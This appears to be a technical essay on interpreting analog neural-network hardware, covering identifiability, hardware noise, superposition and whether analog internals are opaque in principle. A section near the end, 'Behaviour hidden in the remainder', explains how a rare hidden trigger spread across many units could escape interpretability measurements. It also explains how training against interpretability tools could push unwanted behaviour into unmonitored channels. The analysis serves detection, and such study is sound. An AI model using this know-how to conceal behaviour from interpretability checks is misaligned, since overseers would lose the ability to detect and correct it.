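Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data are compatible with only one set of parameter values. Physical devices often have parameters that ordinary data can't determine. For example, when a crossbar represents a weight as the difference between two devices' conductances, 5 minus 15 µS and 20 minus 30 µS give the same outputs on average, so a surrogate fitted to those outputs could contain either pair. Disconnecting the negative device would distinguish them, because the remaining weight would be 5 µS in one case and 20 µS in the other. A researcher needs to know which pair is present to predict how the layer fails, but not to describe what it computes.

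The known structure of a device can make its unknown parameters much easier to find. Consider two crossbar layers with 256 channels between them, where each channel j passes through an amplifier of unknown gain g_j. Let u_j be the current entering that amplifier. An output m is then

y_m = Σ_j B_mj g_j u_j

where B is the weight matrix of the second layer. If the researcher has measured both weight matrices, she can calculate every u_j from the input. Recording a *single* output for 256 suitably varied inputs gives her 256 equations for the 256 gains. In practice, noise makes a gain hard to measure wherever B_mj is close to zero, so she would record a few outputs. If she has not measured B, even perfect recordings of every output give her only the products B_mj g_j, because doubling a gain and halving the weights after it changes nothing.

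If the inputs vary in only ten independent ways, each recorded output supplies ten equations, and she needs at least 26 outputs to find the gains. If the chip sets negative results to zero, the zero outputs are less informative still. A positive output fixes the value of a sum, but a zero shows only that the sum was not positive. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) develops this distinction for whole networks, sorting directions in the space of possible weights into constrained, semi-constrained and unconstrained ones according to how each neuron responded.

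Unrecorded components can make different circuits hard to tell apart. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) constructs a circuit of four neurons in which a researcher records only two. The influence of one recorded neuron on the other can look nearly the same whether it comes from an inhibitory path through a hidden neuron or from the recorded neuron's own recovery period after firing. A surrogate with the wrong hidden part would reproduce that measurement about as well as a correct one. Small differences remain, and the paper suggests that enough data could sometimes reveal them.

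### Evidence from brain wiring

Neuroscientists have tested whether known wiring is enough to infer unknown parameters. The wiring comes from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons in all or part of a brain, which researchers make by imaging thin slices with electron microscopes. A connectome does not show, for example, how quickly each neuron responds, just as a table of conductances leaves out the properties of the amplifiers.

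Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a digital model of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion-detecting pathways. They took the connections from the connectome and trained the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses so that the model could detect motion in videos, without fitting it to any recordings from flies. Its predicted activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier experimental studies.

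This is the most encouraging result available for surrogates, because the model predicted internal signals that the team had not used in the fitting. It depended on the team knowing the wiring and correctly guessing what the circuit was for. A researcher may lack this knowledge for an analog chip. The team also found that the approach is more likely to work when neurons connect to few others. A crossbar connects every input to every output, so the approach may work better for sparse physical networks than for crossbars.

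In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar simulated a "teacher" network that stood for the brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student had the same connections as the teacher but was not given the properties of the teacher's neurons. Recurrent networks, in which signals travel in loops, often behaved quite differently despite having the same wiring. Fitting the student to recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed most of this ambiguity, so the student also reproduced the activity of neurons it had not been fitted to. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* also concludes that one wiring diagram allows many kinds of activity and that a few recordings can show which one occurs.

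The theory also helps choose which neurons to record, which would matter on a chip with few test contacts. However, the evidence comes from simulated teachers, and every student had the right kind of equations. If a real device has an effect that the surrogate's equations leave out, such as the one that made the simulation of Thompson's tone detector fail, more recordings will reveal the error but can't correct it.

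Predicting activity is also not enough to predict the effects of interventions. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a way to estimate how strongly one neuron influences another that gives consistent results even when unrecorded neurons drive both. Its analysis of the connectome suggests that the fly brain's dynamics come largely from small, independent groups of neurons, and that stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. According to the paper, experiments that disturb the neurons are still needed to test how far signals spread.

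### Many explanations for one network

Even if the surrogate passes every test and its parameters are exactly right, a researcher who can read the whole network may still find more than one explanation of it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

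They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and ran what remained. Eighty-five circuits still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, about 45,500 in all. They also started from algorithms for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values between runs, as in activation patching, and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements within the network.

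As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Requiring the network to compute more functions at once reduced this number, up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These tests may exaggerate the problem for realistic networks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has to get very little right to pass, and neurons with continuous values allow many possible thresholds between 0 and 1. The number of explanations fell with more tasks, which suggests that richer behaviour narrows the choice. Still, the result challenges the surrogate method's assumption that the rest is routine once the researcher has a fully readable model.

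The connectome studies examine whether measurements determine the surrogate, while the XOR study examines whether the surrogate determines its explanation. Better measurements of a chip help only with the first problem. The second also arises in ordinary digital models, so analog hardware isn't its cause. Méloux and colleagues note that a researcher may not need a unique explanation if hers predicts the network's behaviour and lets her control it. If she does need to choose between two, she can look for an intervention for which they predict different results and try it on the device.

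### Devices made from a digital design

A chip that engineers program or manufacture from a digital design comes with a reference that a researcher can read exactly. She does not have to fit a surrogate from nothing, only to explain how the chip departs from the design:

y_device(x) = y_reference(x) + d(x)

She measures the difference d on many inputs and fits a small model to it. If d is small and stays small when she makes the same ablations in the chip and the reference, her explanation of the reference probably holds for the chip.

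The difference can be large, though. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) simulated the image classifier ViT-B/16 on phase-change memory one day after programming, with 8-bit readout. The unmodified model classified 44.4% of images correctly, and the paper's method raised this to 82.5% without retraining the network. At half the default noise, even the unmodified model came close to its digital accuracy. Adding voltage drops along the wires changed the corrected model's accuracy by no more than about 0.4 percentage points, even with twice the default wire resistance, but the same effect was the largest circuit error in the simulations by Luquin and colleagues. Whether a surrogate needs to include an effect can therefore depend on the array.

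Physical foundation models, the fixed analog devices that Wright and colleagues proposed in 2026, would be an extreme case of this approach. In the glass version, tiny variations in refractive index serve as parameters, and Wright and colleagues roughly calculate that a trillion of them would fit in a tube about 1 millimetre across and 1 metre long. Engineers would train the design in a digital simulation, so an exact reference would exist before the device was built.

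A researcher would still face several obstacles. Wright and colleagues expect reverse engineering the device to be practically impossible at microscopic scales. They also expect accurate simulations to become impractical for the densest designs. One remedy they mention is to add small digital networks before or after the glass and train them to correct its errors. These networks would be easy to read, but they could change what the whole system computes, so an explanation of the original design would have to include them. If copies of the device varied, each might need its own correction and therefore its own comparison with the reference. Wright and colleagues think this variation could be useful, because a digital manager could assign different tasks to different copies, and they suggest that manufacturers might increase it on purpose.

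Above some size, a device would have no complete digital counterpart. Wright and colleagues doubt that digital computers could train models of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ parameters by simulation, and suggest that existing physical models might help to design larger ones, for instance by predicting gradients. They recommend building devices from separate modules, partly to make them more interpretable. A researcher could record signals and compare the device with its design at module boundaries, and fit a surrogate to one module at a time.

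### Devices that learned in place

A device that learned in place has no design to subtract from its behavior, so its surrogate has to explain everything the device does. The held-out tests are the only protection against a surrogate that imitates the device well but has the wrong mechanism. Rager and Webster hoped the training computer would help explain nanowire networks, but it can't take the place of a design if it holds only a generic surrogate, like the one for the laser crystal. Such a surrogate would predict the network's outputs without revealing anything about the wires.

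The problem's difficulty depends mostly on what the researcher knows about the device's structure. An adaptive resistor network has known equations and measurable conductances, so a surrogate for it has few unknowns, much like the fly model. Many different surrogates will probably fit a disordered device with unknown wiring and only a few contacts.

She can measure the untrained device thoroughly, fit a surrogate to it, and repeat the same measurements at intervals during learning. The early surrogate can then partly substitute for the missing design, and the difference between it and the trained device reflects both learning and any drift. To separate learning from drift, she can leave a nominally identical device untrained beside the first and measure it on the same schedule, though device mismatch makes its drift only a rough guide.

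## How hardware noise changes what a network learns

A network trained directly on a device learns under that device's noise, which restricts the solutions that training can find. The network has to produce each answer from one run, so signal differences too small to distinguish from the noise in that run can't reliably affect its output. A researcher who averages measurements over thousands of runs may detect these differences, but she may not have to explain them.

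### The capacity of a noisy signal

Each layer of an analog network receives the previous layer's signals with the noise already in them, and no later step can restore what the noise has hidden. Claude Shannon's theory of communication sets the limit. If a signal has power S and the noise added to it has power N, each use of the signal conveys at most

C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

bits. Power here means the average square, so a signal that varies ten times as much as its noise has a power ratio of 100. It carries at most ½ log₂ 101, or about 3.3 bits, roughly the information in a choice among ten levels. The formula assumes Gaussian noise, and a system approaches the limit only by spreading a message over many uses. A network that reads the signal once usually gets less.

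A researcher who has measured a signal's average value to within a tenth of its noise has a more precise estimate of that value than the next layer ever gets.

Small differences still have some effect. Suppose two values of a signal differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, and the next stage outputs "yes" whenever it receives more than the midpoint. It outputs "yes" 52% of the time for the higher value and 48% of the time for the lower one. A single run gives almost no information about which value was present, but a million runs with the higher value produce about 40,000 more yeses than a million with the lower. If "yes" is a serious mistake, a researcher may need to explain this difference.

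### Pooling weak signals

The argument also fails if the researcher applies it to one unit at a time, because a network can pool many weak signals. Suppose 100 units carry the same signal, each with independent noise. Adding their outputs multiplies the signal's power by 10,000 and the noise's by only 100, so the signal-to-noise power ratio rises from 100 to 10,000, and the capacity to about 6.6 bits, or roughly 100 levels. A researcher who dismisses every difference smaller than one unit's noise will miss distinctions that the next layer makes easily, just as clamping single cells of small effect in Thompson's circuit missed their combined contribution. To detect these distinctions, she has to pool the units too, with roughly the right weights.

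*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) treats a network's activity as a code in which redundancy across neurons protects against noise. This redundancy greatly reduces how much information the neurons can carry. Together, 100 units that carry the same signal convey 6.6 bits, but they could convey up to 333 bits if they carried different signals.

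Noise shared across units limits how much a network gains by pooling them, as it does for a probe. If a tenth of each unit's noise power is common to all of them, summing 100 units gives 4.9 bits, and adding more cannot raise this above about 5.0 bits unless the weights cancel the shared noise.

### Device mismatch is not noise to the network

The capacity formula counts only errors that change from run to run. Device mismatch stays the same on one chip, so a network trained on that chip can adapt to it and even use it.

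A designer might specify two comparators, circuits that switch on when their input passes a threshold, to switch at 0.50 volts, but on one chip they switch at 0.49 and 0.51 volts. If the first is on and the second is off, the input is between those two values. Training on this chip could turn the pair into a detector for that narrow band. Someone working from the design would conclude that the two comparators always have the same output.

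Suppose the mismatch is 10% of the size of a signal and the read noise is 1%. For a researcher who knows only the design, the signal-to-noise power ratio is 100, which gives a capacity of 3.3 bits. For the network on the chip, the ratio is 10,000 and the capacity is 6.6 bits. The researcher can close this gap by measuring the chip, but until then the network may depend on details that she can't see.

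### Weights that cancel shared noise

Engineers often add noise during training so that a network will tolerate it later. Duque, Freire and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness*, investigated why this works. They simulated a network with two hidden layers of 300 units and added noise to each unit's output. When the noise is the same for every unit in a layer, a unit in the next layer receives

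Σ_j w_ij (a_j + n) = Σ_j w_ij a_j + n Σ_j w_ij

where a_j is the output of unit j, w_ij its weight and n the shared noise. If the weights sum to zero, the noise term disappears. Three weights of 3, −1 and −2, for example, turn a shared shift of 0.2 into 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. Duque and colleagues added a penalty on the size of each sum to the training objective, and the shared noise then had no visible effect on accuracy.

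A network can apparently find such a solution without the penalty. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, trained small digit recognisers with 20 hidden units under several kinds of noise. After training with shared additive noise, accuracy hardly changed even when the test noise was stronger than the training noise. They measured accuracy but not the weights, so the zero-sum explanation is likely but unconfirmed. Noise that multiplied all 20 signals by the same random factor did less damage to begin with, and training with it made little difference. Such noise scales all ten digit scores together, which usually doesn't change which score is highest.

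Zero-sum weights make a network harder to interpret. A strong negative weight may look like evidence against some digit when it mainly balances the positive ones, so a researcher should compare a unit's weights with one another before interpreting any of them. The same cancellation makes the computation more robust to some experimental errors, since an equipment fault that shifts all the inputs equally doesn't change the result.

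### Saturated units

Weights can't cancel noise that differs from unit to unit. Duque and colleagues reduced its effect with a second set of penalties, which kept the weights small and pushed the units towards the flat regions of the sigmoid, a function that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is steepest at an input of 0, where a fluctuation of 0.2 in the input changes the output by about 0.05. At an input of 5, where it is nearly flat (saturated), the same fluctuation changes the output by only about 0.0013.

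The penalties slightly lowered accuracy on a quiet machine but prevented most of the accuracy loss on a noisy one. The table gives results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The last column is the drop in accuracy when the noise variance is 1, as large as the full range of a unit's output.

| Images | Training | Accuracy without noise | Drop with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
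| Digits | Standard | 98.06% | 41.52% |
| Digits | With penalties | 95.62% | 4.77% |
| Clothing | Standard | 87.78% | 53.86% |
| Clothing | With penalties | 85.37% | 7.22% |

Ordinary training with noise also moved the units towards saturation, though less far. In trained networks, Maksimov and colleagues found that the sigmoid filters only noise that enters before it. Additive noise after the sigmoid cut the accuracy of a network with one hidden layer from about 94% to 31.6% at the highest level tested, while noise before it consistently reduced accuracy less. On hardware, how much training must compensate for a unit's noise therefore depends on whether the noise arises at the unit's input or its output.

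Saturation makes recording and patching easier. If most units sit near 0 or 1, a researcher can tell which with a crude instrument, and a small error in a patched value hardly matters. Such a network also has something like the discrete states that Kiener and colleagues consider an advantage of digital systems. But saturation makes gradient attribution misleading. The sigmoid's slope is about 38 times smaller at an input of 5 than at 0, so a unit that decides the answer can receive a score close to zero. Ablation is safer here because switching the unit from 1 to 0 would reveal its importance.

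### Spreading a decision over many units

Duque and colleagues also found that smaller output weights help once the hidden units are saturated. Their explanation is that units at 0 lose no information when their weights shrink. This seems incomplete to me, because halving all the output weights halves both the signal and the noise and doesn't change which digit scores highest.

A penalty on squared weights also favours many small weights over a few large ones. Suppose 100 units all switch from 0 to 1 for the digit 7. One weight of 1 raises the score for 7 by 1 and passes on the full noise of one unit. A hundred weights of 0.01 raise the score by the same amount, but their combined noise is ten times smaller and their penalty is 100 times smaller. The penalty encourages pooling across many units, which protects the network from noise but makes single ablations less informative, since removing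 one of the 100 units lowers the score by only 1%.

Random noise has a similar effect on a linear readout. If every signal has fresh, independent noise of variance σ², the average squared error increases by

σ² Σ_j w_j²

A readout might subtract two nearly identical signals and multiply the difference by 100, which requires weights of 100 and −100. If each signal has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected squared error rises by the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights, or 0.0001 × 20,000 = 2. Training with this noise would therefore favor another solution if one were available. The readout that Carvalho and colleagues moved from a digital model to an analog machine depended on similarly small differences. A readout trained with noise relies on larger differences, so a researcher can follow it with less precise recordings.

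Kolesnikov and Semenova tested such a readout on an echo state network, a reservoir of 1,000 randomly connected neurons. The network predicted a chaotic signal and then received its own predictions as input. When trained without noise, it lost the signal completely at a noise intensity of 10⁻⁶. Training with independent additive noise raised this limit to about 10⁻². Training with shared noise gave no such benefit, although it helped when the network received the true signal at every step.

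These experiments used new noise for every image or time step, so their networks had no fixed mismatch to exploit. Training on a real chip involves both changing noise and fixed mismatch, and the results for one don't transfer to the other.

Kolesnikov, Maksimov and colleagues (2026), in *General aspects of internal noise in spiking neural networks*, studied networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. Noise made a neuron miss some pulses and add about as many false ones, so the total count changed much less than the timing. Their trained network's output was computed from these counts, so an explanation of the network should probably also be about counts rather than individual pulses.

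### Sparse activity

Noise can also make a network use fewer neurons at once. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained networks to reconstruct small photographs from noisy copies. The main network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. As the noise in the copies increased, fewer neurons were active for each image, even though the training objective did not explicitly require this.

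Much of the effect comes from the ReLU. Suppose the noise reaching a neuron has standard deviation s. If the neuron's noise-free input is 0, the noise turns it on half the time, and its output is on average 0.40s too high. If the input is −3s, the noise turns it on about once in 740 runs, and its output is on average only 0.0004s too high. When the input is well above zero, nearly all the noise passes through. Training therefore keeps a neuron's input well below zero unless its output helps the network more than the noise harms it, in which case training pushes the input well above zero. Neurons with similar weights receive similar errors, which add up in the output, so training favours neurons that respond to different things.

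Many neurons became detectors for edges or for small spots that contrast with their surroundings, much like cells in the visual system. The result depended on the activation function. Networks with sigmoid units did not become sparse, because a sigmoid unit's output has little noise both when it is fully on and when it is fully off. This agrees with the saturation that Duque and colleagues saw.

Bricken and colleagues also added noise before the feed-forward layers of a small three-block transformer, then removed it late in training. At a noise level of 3, the share of active neurons fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third, with no significant loss of performance. This seems to make a network easier to interpret, because a researcher has fewer active neurons to explain for each input. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noisy training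 might also reduce polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several unrelated things, but they did not measure it.

The benefit may be smaller on analog hardware, where noise arises inside every layer. When Bricken and colleagues put noise only in front of a deeper layer, the earlier layers produced very large signals, which made the noise relatively small. A chip's limited voltage range would restrict how large the signals could grow. In a convolutional image classifier, training with noise on the input pixels gave a validation accuracy of about 62%, even after the noise was removed, compared with 82% for ordinary training. Some of the classifier's apparent sparsity came from dead neurons, which never responded to any input.

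The effect probably also depends on where the noise arises. Noise in the input reaches every neuron, so neurons with identical weights all make the same error, and averaging them gains nothing. Noise that arises separately in each neuron does average out across copies. Hardware noise should therefore favour redundancy more than the noise in these experiments, whereas noise in the input should push the network towards a few specialised neurons.

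### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Sparse activity doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. Polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to unrelated features, is usually explained by superposition, which results from a shortage of neurons. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that it can also arise by accident when a network has plenty of neurons. The random starting weights sometimes give two unrelated features the same best neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. Lecomte et al. find, in theory and experiments, that noise inside the network is one cause of this accidental overlap. Another is regularisation, the penalties that engineers add to keep a network simple.

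With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting with the same best neuron. Roughly five pairs would therefore collide, even though the network has ten neurons for every feature. Not every collision would last, because sharing a neuron causes errors when two features often appear together, and reducing those errors favors separating them.

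The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that superposition has been established in simplified settings and observed in trained models. It adds that a neuron's mixed responses don't show what caused the mixing. To show that a layer holds more features than it has neurons, a researcher has to recover that many features from its signals, which labeling individual neurons can't do.

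This finding is compatible with that of Bricken and colleagues. Noise can make a network easier to interpret by reducing the number of neurons that each feature uses, but also harder to interpret by leaving some of those neurons with two unrelated features. To find the balance for a particular chip, one could train the same network with and without the chip's noise from several random starting points, count the neurons that respond to unrelated features, and check by ablation how well explanations of single neurons predict the output.

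### Behaviour hidden in the remainder

The online essay *Lurking in the Noise* argues that it is dangerous to treat whatever an explanation fails to predict as noise, which is tempting when noise limits the network. In its main example, a biologist's model of a bacterium explains 90% of the variation in how much protein each RNA molecule produces. She tests every protein, finds none that works above 40 °C, and sterilises her equipment at that temperature. But one RNA molecule is folded into a knot that opens in the heat and starts the production of protective proteins, so the bacterium survives and kills her. RNA folding also caused the unexplained 10%.

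The essay argues that "noise exists in the map, not the territory". Evolution shaped the whole bacterium, including the part the model left out, and training likewise shapes the whole network. The bacteria example overstates how hostile bacteria are. One reader pointed out that pathogens need their hosts to spread, so evolution doesn't select them simply to kill, and a reply accepted this. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that selection also acted on the unexplained part.

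The essay extends the argument to features in superposition. Eight features can share three dimensions in many arrangements, each with a different pattern of interference, and the essay claims that training will produce one in which the interference is useful. There is some evidence that interference affects what models predict. *Signal in the Noise* (2026) examined pairs of features with unrelated meanings that interfered with each other in two small language models. Interventions based on these pairs changed the models' predictions, and patterns that the two models shared also worked on other models. However, this doesn't show that the interference is useful. The interference weights that Olah and colleagues studied did nothing useful and differed between training runs.

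On an analog device, a researcher can measure how much of what her explanation misses is noise by running every input twice. Half the average squared difference between the two outputs estimates the variance of the noise. Suppose her explanation misses 10% of the output's variance and noise accounts for 4%. The other 6% is the same in every run, so the network is doing something she has not explained. Noise can cause random errors, but it can't contain a hidden rule such as the bacterium's response to heat, because its value on a given run doesn't depend on the input.

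A small systematic remainder can include a large effect on rare inputs. If one input in 10,000 moves the output by ten standard deviations, it adds only 10² / 10,000 = 1% to the variance, so a high percentage of explained variance can't rule out such an effect.

The capacity argument does limit how such a response could work. For a network to recognise a rare trigger with 99% accuracy in a single run, with equal rates of misses and false alarms, its internal signals have to differ from normal by about 4.7 standard deviations of the noise. If the whole difference were in one unit, it would be easy to see. But if 10,000 units with independent noise shared it equally, each would differ by only 0.047 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula for patching, detecting that in one unit would take about 7,300 runs with the trigger and as many without. A researcher who pooled the units correctly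 could see the difference in a single run, but she would first need to know the trigger or the pattern of differences across units.

To test whether an explanation of a layer is missing something, a researcher can split the layer's recorded signals into the part the explanation accounts for and the remainder, then run input A with its own explained part and the remainder from input B. If the output changes by more than noise and equipment error can explain, the remainder contains information the network uses. This works for pooled signals too, because she swaps all of them at once, but it can't reveal a response to an input she hasn't tried.

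The essay also warns against using interpretability tools as a training target, since training may then move the unwanted behaviour to places the tools don't detect. On a chip that learns in place, penalising activity in the recorded channels could push the behaviour into unrecorded channels or into device mismatch that nobody has measured.

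## Whether analog internals are opaque in principle

Read noise, drift, device mismatch and a shortage of test contacts all make an analog network more expensive to study. Someone might draw a stronger conclusion, that nobody could understand such a network at any price. The argument would go like this:

1. To understand a network's internals, a researcher needs exact and repeatable access to them.
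2. An analog device that has learned to use its own quirks does not allow exact and repeatable access.
3. Therefore, nobody can understand its internals.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Two meanings of "opaque"

Philosophers have studied opacity mostly in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and the person. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another finds trivial. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all the relevant elements.

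Nobody knows how Thompson's tone detector stored the length of a pulse, so it is opaque in the weaker sense, but the argument above requires opacity in the stronger sense.

Humphreys thinks that most digital simulations are opaque in the stronger sense, because they run so many steps so quickly that no group of people could follow them. If a network uses a trillion weights once each, a person checking one multiplication per second would need about 32,000 years. This opacity comes from the number of steps rather than from noise, so it affects a large digital network even if a researcher can read its numbers exactly, and it hardly affects the four analog oscillators that Carvalho and colleagues trained to recognise digits.

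Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements of a process are relevant. If the elements are large, such as the state of the whole simulation at one moment, there are few of them and a scientist can know them. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. The same problem arises on a chip, where a researcher can't know the current through every memory cell at every instant, but most fluctuations in those currents make no difference to the answer.

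Beisbart also considers a definition by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, under which a computation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. He finds it too narrow. The definition is also a poor fit for some analog hardware, because a step can only be correct if somebody specified what it should compute. A device that learned in place has no such specification, unlike a chip whose weights were copied from a digital network.

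Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also argues that opacity comes in degrees. On this view, one can ask how much harder an analog network is to understand than a digital one of the same size, and the answer may differ from device to device.

Opacity can be a matter of degree and still have a physical cause. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) describes opacity as the inability of a responsible person to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a known useful output. The paper sets aside how much of this inability comes from physical reality and how much from a judgment about costs and benefits. The argument over whether analog hardware is opaque in principle depends on that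 distinction.

### Do analog devices rule out exact access?

The philosopher John Haugeland's 1981 definition of a digital device seems to support the second premise. According to him, a digital device has a set of types, such as 0 and 1, and procedures for writing and reading them that can succeed completely and almost always do. Parking a car inside a garage is such a procedure, because once the car is all the way in, nothing is left to improve. Analog devices use procedures that only approximate, like parking in the exact centre of the garage. A smaller margin of error is harder to achieve, and the margin never reaches zero.

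If "exact" means a margin of zero, the second premise is true of every device that is analog in Haugeland's sense. But Haugeland adds that there is no limit to how small a margin better procedures may achieve. If the first premise requires only a margin small enough for the purpose, the second premise no longer follows from his definition, and whether it is true depends on the device, the instruments and the claim the researcher wants to test. The argument works only if "exact" has the same meaning in both premises, and under the strict meaning the first premise is much harder to defend.

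Physics limits the precision of a single reading, but usually not enough to matter here. A 25 µS cell read at 0.2 volts for 127 nanoseconds passes about four million electrons. Random variation in their number would change the reading by at most about 0.05%, far less than the 2% or so that IBM's converter can distinguish.

The limit is closer in an optical device that uses little light. Suppose a signal averages 100 photons, so that the number varies by about 10% from run to run. If a researcher diverts a tenth of the light to a detector, she collects about ten photons, which gives an error of over 30%, and the next layer receives a weaker signal. No detector could measure the signal on that run accurately without taking more of the light. She can still find the average signal, since 10,000 runs would give her 100,000 photons and an error of about 0.3%.

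A device can also be analog without being continuous. In *Analog and Digital* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis describes a computer that represents numbers by electrical resistance. Its variable resistors could use sliding contacts, or switches that each bring a whole number of 1-ohm resistors into the circuit. Lewis counts both versions as analog. In the version with switches, a researcher could read a number exactly by counting the resistors in the circuit.

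If engineers program every memory cell on a chip to one of 64 known levels, and both the programming error and the reading error are small compared with the gap between levels, a researcher can round each reading to the nearest level and recover the intended number exactly. She still doesn't know the cell's exact conductance, but she knows the stored weight as well as she would on a digital machine.

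### What digital hardware guarantees

Digital machines are made of the same noisy materials as analog ones. Lavagnino, in *Digital and Analog Texts*, quotes Haugeland's remark that "digital" is "a mundane engineering notion, root and branch", a practical way of coping with noise and drift. Digital circuits keep pushing voltages towards a high or low extreme, which removes small errors before they can accumulate.

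Lavagnino illustrates this with Peter Gutmann's account of magnetic disks. When a disk drive writes a 1 over an old 0, the signal left on the disk is closer to 0.95, and when it writes a 1 over an old 1, closer to 1.05. The drive reads both as 1. Someone with an oscilloscope can tell the two signals apart and recover the overwritten data, but the difference cannot affect anything the computer does next.

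An analog layer would pass the difference of 0.10 to the next layer, where it could affect the answer. The important advantage of a digital machine is therefore that its result depends only on the bits, as long as the hardware works properly. A researcher can then list everything that could have influenced the result, even if the list is too long to read.

An interpreter has no complete list of the physical quantities that matter in a device that learned in place. The device might use stray capacitance, heat, or something that nobody has thought to measure. Thompson's circuit, which ran on a chip made for digital logic, shows that using a digital chip rules out such effects only if the circuit follows the design rules. Lavagnino notes that the concepts of analog and digital apply less well to systems without an overt design or explicit rules for interpretation, which seems right for devices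 trained in place.

### The algorithm, the hardware and a single run

In 2020, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in computational systems. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

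An analog network has wiring and conductances in place of code. In the two-by-two crossbar from earlier, column 1 contains cells of 10 and 30 µS and delivers 5 µA on average when the row voltages are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Suppose a comparator outputs "yes" when the current exceeds 5.02 µA. On one run the current happens to be 5.03 µA, so the output is "yes".

| Kind of transparency | What the researcher wants to know | What she needs |
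|---|---|---|
| Functional | The circuit counts row 2 three times as heavily as row 1 and compares the sum with a threshold | Average outputs for several inputs |
| Structural | One cell of 10 µS and one of 30 µS produce this weighting | Measurements of the two cells, within some error |
| Run | Why the circuit answered "yes" this time | The noise in that particular run |

For the functional and structural questions, exact repetition would only save time, because one run would replace many. The run question is different because the next run will have different noise. The extra 0.03 µA could have come from the smaller cell if its conductance rose briefly to 10.15 µS, from the larger one if it rose to 30.3 µS, or from both. She can't tell which from a recording of the column current. A digital machine that repeats exactly would let her rerun the calculation and inspect every step.

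She can still estimate how likely noise was to produce the "yes". If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 µA, the threshold is two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average current, and the circuit outputs "yes" for this input about 25% of the time. The explanation is that the average was close to the threshold and noise pushed the current over it. If the average had been 0.15 µA below the threshold, noise alone would have produced a "yes" about once in 3.5 million runs, and she should suspect a fault, a change in the chip or an effect that her model leaves out.

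The division isn't exact. Device-specific learning can also reduce structural transparency, because parts of the hardware other than the conductances may matter. Digital systems often lack run transparency too, as with the language models whose answers changed with the number of other users, although changing the software can restore it in that case.

### A microprocessor with perfect access

The first premise makes exact access a requirement for understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a system to which they had exact access. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record every transistor, remove any of them, and repeat a run as often as they liked.

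They then applied standard methods from neuroscience. When they removed transistors one at a time, about 1,560 turned out to be necessary for all three games, and about as many could be removed without any effect. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. These transistors help with some simple operation, such as addition, that the game happens to use, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Some transistors also switched at rates that depended on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, which could be mistaken for a role in vision.

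Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information. An engineer would explain this processing in terms of registers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle for fetching and carrying out instructions. The analysis did not clearly show any of these.

Their result shows that imperfect access isn't the only obstacle to understanding. A researcher who removed all the noise from an analog chip might still have most of her work to do. This does not directly refute the first premise, since access can be necessary for understanding without being sufficient.

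Critics can reply that the experiment was not a fair test of the methods. A processor has a rigid design with little redundancy, unlike a brain or a trained network, and removing single transistors is a crude intervention. People also understand the 6502. Enthusiasts reconstructed its circuit from photographs of the silicon, and Jonas and Kording's simulation relied on that work. They and the chip's engineers knew what kinds of parts a processor has. Nobody designed the parts of a device that learned in place, and it may have no parts with separate functions. The lack of suitable concepts may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the lack of precision.

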